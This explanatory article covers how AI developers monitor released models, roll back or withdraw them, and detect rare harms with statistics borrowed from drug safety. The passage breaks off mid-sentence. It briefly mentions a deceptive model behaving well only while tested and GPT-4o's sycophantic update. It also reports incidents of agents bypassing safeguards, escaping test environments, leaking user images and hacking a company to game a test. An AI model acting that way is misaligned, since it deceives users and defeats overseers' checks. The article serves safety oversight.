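# Monitoring AI models after release, and withdrawing them when release may be irreversible

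## Which releases can be undone, and why testing before release is not enough

Post-release monitoring of an AI model means watching what the model does once the public uses it, and correcting or removing it if it causes harm. The EU's AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as all the work a provider does to collect and review experience from use, so that it notices when it must act immediately. Drug regulators and makers of cars and household goods have done similar work for decades, and most of the evidence on how well it works comes from them.

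An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Whether a developer can undo a release therefore depends on who holds the weights.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release matter when considering whether a release can be undone.

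| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Prompts and answers, within its own privacy rules | The model and its filters, for all users at once | Access for one user or for everyone |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Whatever the partner passes on | The model, through the partner | Access, through the partner |
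| Weights given to selected parties | What the recipients report | Only copies that recipients agree to update | Further supply; existing copies only by contract |
| Weights published | Almost nothing about private use | Only copies that users choose to update | Its own download page |

Developers have the most control over a model when it runs on their own servers. Solaiman notes that they can track users, limit how many requests users send and revoke their access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adds finer controls: filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take in at once, blocking it from calling other software, or restricting access to approved customers. Its scheme excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because such restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

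Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company instead. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe two such arrangements for Claude, its family of models, one hosted and managed by Amazon and the other by Google. How much Anthropic sees differs between them, even for the same model. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Amazon's cloud division AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but it does not share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon's reviewers may therefore see a pattern of misuse that Anthropic does not. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. The power to act on misuse is also split, since AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to suspend a customer who breaks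 the terms or does not reply to its questions.

A developer can also share weights under contract with a few chosen parties, such as research groups. Anyone else who gets hold of the files can still run them without being bound by the contract. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical measure, though still a barrier to sharing. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

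*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of public model weights "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse to a source, and a repaired version helps only those who install it. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, is a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that removing weights from the main hosting platforms can still limit who obtains them. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

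### Rollback, suspension, withdrawal and recall

A rollback replaces a released version of a model with an earlier one. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew it had a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

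In a suspension, the developer cuts off access but can restore it later. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Officials feared that attackers could jailbreak Fable by using clever prompts to get past its safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the evidence justified the order, but could comply only by disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month, and Fable became available again worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

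Withdrawing a product stops its supply but does not necessarily affect copies already released. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after launch, because of its toxic output. A recall applies to the copies already released, as when a carmaker asks owners to bring in their cars for a new airbag. The AI Act similarly defines withdrawal as any measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable it.

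Common usage is looser. Anthropic spoke of "recalling" Fable in its statement, although customers held no copies to send back. This does little harm for a hosted model, because users can no longer run the model once the developer stops supplying it. The choice of word matters a good deal for an open-weight model, because the developer can withdraw it in minutes by deleting the download page, but every saved copy will still work.

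### Why tests before release miss rare harms

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the April 2025 update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the favorable results. None of the evaluations that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy, so a bigger test of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the same favorable result.

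Tests miss other harms because these arise only under conditions the tests do not reproduce. O'Brien and colleagues mention interactions with other software and organizations, malicious users with unexpected ideas, and effects that take a long time to develop. They also consider that a deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. After release, outsiders also find better ways to prompt a model, connect it to tools, or run it as an agent that works through long tasks alone, and any of these can give it abilities it did not show in testing.

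When a drug trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions help in judging tests of AI models before release. OpenAI's evaluations were not thorough enough. Even testers who look for exactly the right problem can miss it if their sample is too small.

Suppose that each trial (one patient, or one prompt) leads to the harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials in a row all pass without harm is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the testers see no harm at all, they can rule out with 95% confidence every value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out solves

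(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might think a procedure safe because they have not yet had a disaster with it. They give the rule for *n* above 30. It is already close at *n* = 30, where it gives a bound of 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. Medical writers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators expect companies to use it.

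If 3,000 patients receive a new drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Among a million people who later take the drug, as many as 1,000 cases would still be consistent with the trial. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about three out of four trials of this size will have no cases.

The same calculation is less reassuring for AI because the exposure is much larger. If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could therefore produce up to 30,000 failures daily and still be consistent with the test result. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need to test 300 million prompts without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*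 (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that real test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

The test is even less informative about subgroups. If only 100 of the 10,000 prompts come from people in a mental health crisis and the model fails on none of them, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 3%.

A small test can give a rough forecast of risk at a larger scale if testers estimate the probability that each query will draw out the harmful behavior. A count of zero failures gives no such forecast, since a request that a model nearly always refuses may still work once in several thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated these probabilities and found that the highest rose along a predictable curve as the number of queries grew. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest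 queries in a small test and extended it. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of their forecasts of misuse. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous query, across several test sizes, were too low 34% of the time.

Both the rule of three and this method assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use, but they usually don't. Test designers write prompts, or have another model write them, about dangers they have already thought of, instead of sampling at random as a pollster does. Many of the prompts are similar, so 10,000 may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. Most tests also consist of short exchanges, whereas a user may talk to a model for hours. A trial with real users before launch corrects some of this, though Jones and colleagues note that it cannot capture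 how use changes over time.

The mismatch can also exaggerate the danger. If every test prompt is a deliberate attack and the model withstands them all, the failure rate among ordinary users is probably well under the bound. But nobody can say how far under, and attackers also try prompts that aren't in the test set. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic still said that someone would probably find one eventually, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study successful attacks.

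### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Medicine had to deal with harm discovered late long before AI did. Pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines already on the market, grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in many countries gave thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs, in thousands of babies before the link was discovered in 1961. *Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries* traces the World Health Organization's commitment to pharmacovigilance to that disaster. In 1968 the WHO set up an international monitoring program, whose database held 35 million reports of suspected harm by July 2023. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose adapting the methods of pharmacovigilance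 to AI systems in healthcare, where they say incidents after deployment are "not uncommon".

Borrowing from drug monitoring makes sense for rare harms. The arithmetic of detecting them is the same, and both drugs and models go quickly from thousands of trials to millions of users, including kinds of people the testers did not study. Premarket tests of thalidomide did not cover harm to the unborn child, much as OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy. Some harms also take months to appear, such as organ damage or growing dependence on a chatbot, so a test that lasts a few weeks will miss them.

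Developers of hosted AI models have an advantage over drug companies in monitoring their products. A drug company doesn't see patients take its drug and has to estimate how many did, whereas the developer of a hosted model can count every conversation, reread those it has kept, and run a suspect prompt on the same model again.

The comparison with drugs is much weaker when people cause the harm deliberately. How often a drug damages the liver depends on chemistry and on who takes it, and stays fairly steady. But a model's failure rate can jump overnight if someone posts a working jailbreak for others to copy, and even extensive past experience gives no firm bound on the rate after that.

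Models also change faster than drugs. A tablet sold today normally contains the same active substance as one sold ten years ago, so evidence about it accumulates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of launching it in ChatGPT. Strictly speaking, each new version sets *n* back to zero. Some of the earlier evidence does carry over, but no one can reliably estimate how much. The April 2025 update went wrong through a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

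A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, and that person's doctor can usually find out which drug it was. Thalidomide harmed unborn children, but their mothers knew which pills they had taken. By contrast, victims of AI-written fraud or faked videos have often never used the model involved and cannot tell which one it was. Tse and colleagues add that users of open-weight models can remove any built-in marks that identify output as AI-generated. A system that waits for users to report harm, as drug monitoring largely does, will miss many of these cases.

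When a regulator bans a drug, the factory stops making it, and the remaining tablets are used up, thrown away or expire. Copies of a model's weights do not expire, and making more costs almost nothing. One person who removes an open-weight model's safeguards can also share the altered version with everyone else, so the number of dangerous copies may keep rising after the developer has withdrawn the original.

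## Collecting reports of harm after release

Regulators learn about a medicine's harms after it goes on sale by waiting for people to report suspected harms and by searching medical records for harms that nobody has reported. The developer of a hosted model can use both methods, but the developer of an open-weight model can make little use of either.

### What happens to a drug report

Suppose a patient in Britain develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new antibiotic. She, her doctor or her pharmacist can report it through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 in response to thalidomide. This is called a spontaneous report because nobody asked for it. The person filing it only needs to suspect that the drug was to blame.

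A report of a suspected drug reaction must at least identify a patient, a reporter, the suspected drug and the suspected reaction. Balendran and colleagues say a useful report also includes the dose, the dates of treatment, the batch number, the reason for the prescription, the patient's other medicines, and the treatment and outcome of the reaction. The batch number can reveal a manufacturing fault, and one of the other medicines may have caused the reaction.

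Trained staff then code the reports using MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators and drug companies share across languages. If one doctor writes "jaundiced" and another writes "icterus", staff assign both the same term. This lets an analyst retrieve every case of jaundice at once, or widen the search to all liver disorders.

The report enters the database of Britain's medicines regulator, which shares it with VigiBase, the WHO's international database. In the United States, a doctor or patient would report through MedWatch, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) portal, and the report would enter the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Manufacturers must also pass on reports they receive, so the same case can arrive twice and analysts have to remove duplicates. Pooling reports across countries helps most with rare reactions, because two cases may look like a coincidence in one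 country but probably not when twenty countries each have two.

### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. A median of 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

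The spread in reporting rates matters more than the median. If a regulator receives 60 reports of liver failure and doctors report 6% of cases, about 1,000 patients have had it. The number is about 330 if doctors report 18% of cases, and 3,000 if they report 2%. So a regulator can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying every count by the same factor.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than others. In five general-practice studies in the review, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022), describes 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% were reported to the national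 program. Individual hospitals can do far better. One Australian center had filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

Reporting also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the drugs. In Ghana, reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023), though the drugs are unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous over that period. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review by the same team, which found that health workers' knowledge and attitudes strongly influence whether they report.

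### Searching records instead of waiting

Spontaneous reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Two hundred reports would be alarming among 10,000 users but perhaps trivial among 10 million. Sales figures can serve as a rough substitute. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that followed patients directly.

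The FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 act of Congress, comes closer to measuring the true rate of harm. Health insurers and other partners convert their records of prescriptions and hospital visits to a common format. The FDA sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it on its own computers and returns summary counts, so the patients' records stay where they are. The FDA learns how many people took a drug, for how long, and how many of them later went to the hospital with a problem such as internal bleeding.

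After the blood thinner dabigatran reached the American market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency used a pilot version of Sentinel and found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the standard drug. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had probably stopped reporting it.

Active surveillance of this kind also helped to quickly discover rare clotting and heart problems after COVID-19 vaccination, according to *Artificial intelligence in vaccine development*. But insurance records contain only what someone billed for, so they miss drugs bought without a prescription and symptoms for which the patient never saw a doctor. They are most useful when the regulator is already looking for a particular reaction.

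### Copying the drug system for AI

Balendran and colleagues propose a report for an "adverse AI-system reaction" in healthcare. Patients, clinicians, hospitals, researchers and developers could file one. It would record the model version, the hardware and software, how the data was processed, any other systems involved, and the sequence of events that led to the error. Reports without sensitive data could go on a public platform such as GitHub, where programmers already track bugs, and the rest could go into a restricted database. Balendran and colleagues also want a shared vocabulary, regular safety updates like those drug companies write, and a public list of known failures.

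Much of this would also work for general chatbots. The model version would replace the batch number. Few users know which version answered them, but the developer of a hosted model can add it to the report automatically. A shared vocabulary would keep reports such as "it agreed with everything I said" and "it fed my delusion" from being classified as unrelated problems.

Other parts transfer less well. Drug leaflets call a reaction "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, and Balendran and colleagues want AI documentation to classify failures by frequency too. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure in just under 1 in 10,000 conversations would still occur almost 10,000 times daily.

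The larger problem is that harm may go unnoticed. A hospital has staff who can recognize a wrong answer, while a person alone with a chatbot has at most a feedback button and may like the harmful answer. Trial users of OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025 liked it. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect flattery or emotional dependence. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google, reached a similar view of health chatbots in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. They consider complaints and individual serious incidents unlikely to be enough on their own.

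A developer with conversation logs could at least measure the problem as Hazell and Shakir did. It could draw a random sample, have experts count the failures, and check how many of the affected users had complained.

### Reading conversations without people reading them

Such a sample would be small, because nobody can read millions of conversations a day and most users would not want anyone to. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to address both problems. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar requests have similar numbers, and uses these to group the conversations into clusters. A model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system drops clusters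 that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy is probably lower in practice. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, 100 million would cost about $49,000, which a large developer could afford.

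When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

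Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. In a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of how much damage their monsters could do.

Clustering finds patterns, so it misses a single case of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the conversation, so a developer may see that a user asked about an overdose without learning whether the user took one. A drug report has the opposite weakness, because the doctor knows what happened to the patient but not how many others took the drug safely.

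Even a large sample may contain few cases of harmful behavior. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and put the rate of requests that broke Anthropic's election rules at about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations. Because of chance variation, a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a third of 0.002% to more than twice it.

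Outsiders have started to get limited access to this kind of data. In a pilot that Anthropic describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups designed their own studies and analyzed the results, while Anthropic ran the data collection. Wider access could expose users' private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient chats it targeted. Auditors whom Anthropic commissioned for the pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

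### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the best-known figures from conversation monitoring. The company estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed certain signs, and the share of messages that did.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
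| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

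OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such low figures substantially. If 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Counting the flags would then give a rate of 0.16% instead of 0.07%. Human review only partly solves this problem. When clinicians judged whether the model's responses in these areas were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

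The estimates also omit how often ChatGPT responded badly, which is the most important number for safety. OpenAI said that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory responses in real mental-health conversations by 65%, but it did not give the original rate. Falls from 10% to 3.5% and from 1% to 0.35% are both cuts of 65%, but they mean very different amounts of harm when hundreds of thousands of people are involved. The figures do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal.

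### Misuse, and how long to keep the logs

People who misuse a model don't report themselves, so a developer has to look for them. One form of misuse is illicit distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new defenses have cut the amount collected by 90% to 99%.

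Investigators usually need to connect activity across accounts and days. Requests made with a stolen password, for instance, look ordinary one at a time. But many businesses have bought "zero data retention", under which the developer discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Banks, law firms and hospitals often have legal reasons to insist on it, so the customers with the most sensitive work are among those whose activity the developer sees least. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organizations with such agreements from their analysis, even when investigating abuse.

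Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 to close this gap, and many customers objected. Anthropic and OpenAI then each designed a compromise. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems search them for serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, with no need for Anthropic's staff to review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system in which OpenAI also receives a signal showing only the type and severity of the activity. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, because US law requires it to report them.

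Both designs can catch a thief using a bank's account, because the bank wants to know. Anthropic's is weaker if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the customer receives the warning. OpenAI can still suspend such a customer, but its staff have to decide without seeing the conversation, and a customer with a legitimate reason has to volunteer the evidence on appeal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic also doesn't say how long a stretch of traffic its systems examine. An attacker who knew could spread requests over a longer period to avoid detection. When OpenAI announced its system, outsiders lacked the technical details needed to check the privacy claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

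Longer retention and human review would catch more misuse, but they would also create a larger store of confidential material that thieves could steal and courts could demand. They might also drive cautious customers to open-weight models, which they can run privately without the developer seeing how they are used.

### Outside researchers and public databases

Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately to the maker, who fixes them before the details become public. AI developers have adopted the practice for jailbreaks. A good report gives the model version, the exact prompts, the output, and how often the attack works, so the developer can reproduce the jailbreak. Some developers pay bounties. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards on subjects such as biological weapons.

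Bounties attract skilled people to problems that ordinary users would never report. They also steer those people toward whatever the developer pays for, so a prize for jailbreaks will reveal little about emotional dependence. One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so reporting it to only one company can leave the others exposed. A flaw report shows that a failure is possible, but not how often users run into it.

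Public incident databases collect reports of harm from any AI model. Balendran and colleagues name the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014. The WHO's drug database has thousands of times as many reports, but the difference reflects a half-century of organized reporting more than relative danger. The AI databases rely heavily on news stories, so they include bizarre or fatal cases but miss many more ordinary ones.

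A large count can also be hard to interpret. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing safeguards or escaping from test environments. Her sources were anonymous. The total included both real-world events and internal tests, some of which deliberately provoked the models, and it counted failed attempts along with successful ones. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

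The total is less startling when compared with the number of test runs. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at 500,000 runs a 2% rate would produce 10,000 incidents. But some of the real events were serious. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website, and hacked an outside company to do better on a cybersecurity test. A useful public register would need to separate tests from real use, and attempted harm from actual harm.

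### What is left when the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer sends nothing back to the developer. The developer has no logs to cluster, no accounts to investigate, and no count of conversations from which to calculate a rate of harm. Other sources provide a little of the missing information.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
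| Hosting platforms, where people publish and download models | Which altered versions exist, and how their makers describe them | Private copies, and versions that people pass on elsewhere |
| Download counts | Roughly how much interest a model attracts | How many people use it, how often, and for what |
| Companies that run open-weight models for customers | Conversations on their own servers, if they keep them | Everyone who runs the model privately |
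| Reports from victims | The harm itself | Which model produced it, in most cases |
| Devices that police seize | Installed models, and sometimes prompts and outputs | Anyone the police do not already suspect |

Download counts are the easiest figures to misread as the denominator for a rate of harm. One person may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated testing system may download it a thousand times without ever prompting it. A model's count also excludes its derivatives, which others make by training it further, merging it with another model or compressing it. Reported harms divided by downloads could therefore be ten or a thousand times too high or too low, and nobody could tell which.

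The number of harms a model has caused is also hard to establish, since victims often cannot tell which model was involved. If investigators do find the program behind a faked nude photograph, it may be an app with its own brand name, built on a version of the model that has been modified more than once. They would still need to work out whether the original model could already make such images or whether someone added that ability later.

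An examiner can sometimes settle that question from a seized computer by comparing the files on it with published weights and running the same prompts again. This happens months after the harm, and only for the few offenders whom the police catch with the files still on the disk.

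## Telling a real signal from noise

Regulators can compare reports of harm across drugs even when they don't know how many people took each one. If liver problems make up a far larger share of the reports about one drug than about others, that drug may be damaging livers. Regulators call this disproportionality analysis. Anyone with enough reports could apply it to AI models, including open-weight ones, as long as the reports name the model.

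### Comparing reports with other reports

Suppose a developer has received 10,000 complaints about its hosted models, 1,000 of them about a new version. Reviewers have picked out those in which the model encouraged self-harm.

| | Encouraged self-harm | All other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | *c* = 60 | *d* = 8,940 | 9,000 |

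The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of complaints that concern self-harm in the two rows:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (30/1,000) / (60/9,000) = 4.5.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (30 × 8,940) / (970 × 60) ≈ 4.6.

The two measures nearly agree when the harm accounts for a small share of all reports, as it does here.

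A chi-squared statistic then measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Self-harm accounts for 90 of the 10,000 complaints, so if the version made no difference, about 9 of the new version's 1,000 complaints would be about self-harm. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The cell for self-harm complaints about the new version contributes (30 − 9)²/9 = 49, and all four cells add up to about 55. By chance alone, the total would exceed 4 less than one time in twenty.

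The usual screening rule flags a pair with a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three reports, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). The rule applies a small correction that lowers chi-squared here to about 52, and the new version still easily meets all three thresholds. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* applied a slightly stricter rule to the FDA's 2025 reports and ranked the flagged pairs by whether they recurred from one quarter to the next. A developer could do the same from week to week.

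Cutroneo and colleagues insist on calling a result such as a PRR of 4.5 a "signal of disproportionate reporting", because it describes what people report and not how often the harm occurs. The new version doesn't necessarily harm 4.5 times as many users. Complaints on unrelated subjects can also change the PRR. If 3,000 more users complained that the new version had an irritating voice, self-harm would make up only 30 of 4,000 complaints. The PRR would drop to about 1.1 and the signal would disappear, although the model would be just as dangerous as before.

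### When there are only a few reports

A new version has few reports on its first day, and small counts can produce very high ratios. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of some harm and receive one, the observed count is 100 times the expected count. The three-report minimum excludes this case, but it is a crude filter, because three reports against an expected 0.03 give the same ratio.

Bayesian methods deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls ratios toward 1, most strongly where there is little data. One simple form adds a half to both the observed and the expected count. The single report then has a ratio of 1.5/0.51, or 2.9, so it now ranks below the 30 self-harm reports against an expected 9, which have a ratio of 30.5/9.5, or 3.2.

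The information component, a widely used measure, is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. Analysts usually look for a 95% interval entirely above zero. Another method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, estimates how much ratios vary across the whole database and adjusts each ratio based on that variation. With this method, analysts typically flag a pair only when the lower end of a 90% interval is at least 2.

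Shrinkage is a poor guide when a single case is convincing by itself. Regulators keep lists of serious medical conditions that are rare but very often caused by drugs, and they investigate these after a few reports. For AI, one conversation in which a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent would justify an investigation whatever the ratio.

### What a news story does to the figures

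Now suppose the new version is exactly as safe as the others. The developer would then expect 6.5 complaints about self-harm alongside the 970 other complaints. But a newspaper runs a story saying the version encourages self-harm, and users who have had such conversations become 4.6 times as likely to report them. The developer receives 30 reports, and every number in the table is the same as before. If 6% of affected users would normally have complained, the story only had to raise that share to 28%.

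Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, warns that suicidality is especially prone to it, because people report striking events more readily than inconspicuous ones. Reports of a drug reaction rise sharply after some official warnings but barely change after others, so an analyst can't correct for publicity with a standard factor.

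Dates help somewhat, because the developer can repeat the analysis using only reports it received before the story. It can also sort reports by the date of the conversation. A sudden rise in complaints about conversations from weeks earlier suggests that the story, rather than a change in the model, caused the rise. But some users will give the wrong date or blame the version they read about. A random sample of logged conversations, read by people who don't know which version produced them, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on users deciding to complain.

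### Looking at the data every day

A developer that has just released a model will want to check its monitoring data daily, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose nothing has changed and the analyst uses a standard significance test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the analyst runs the test at ten evenly spaced points as the data grows, and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

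Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5% however often the analyst checks the data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses one such test, the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), in its Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through the records of several health care organizations. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) gives the formula and the exact thresholds.

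Let *c* be the number of harms so far and *μ* the number expected if the new product is no riskier than usual. If the product multiplies the risk by *R*, the expected number is *Rμ*. Using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of seeing *c* harms at the higher risk, divided by the probability at the usual risk, is

*e*^((1 − *R*)*μ*) × *R*^*c*.

Nobody knows *R* in advance, so the test uses the value that fits the data best, which is *c*/*μ*. Taking logarithms gives

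LLR = *μ* − *c* + *c* ln(*c*/*μ*)

whenever *c* is greater than *μ*. The analyst raises an alarm if this log-likelihood ratio reaches a fixed critical value before a planned end point.

Suppose a developer sends 1% of its 10 million daily conversations to a new version. On the old version, one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain serious failure, so the developer expects one failure a day among the 100,000 conversations it has diverted. It plans to watch for 20 days and to require at least three failures before any alarm. The critical value is then 3.29, which gives these limits:

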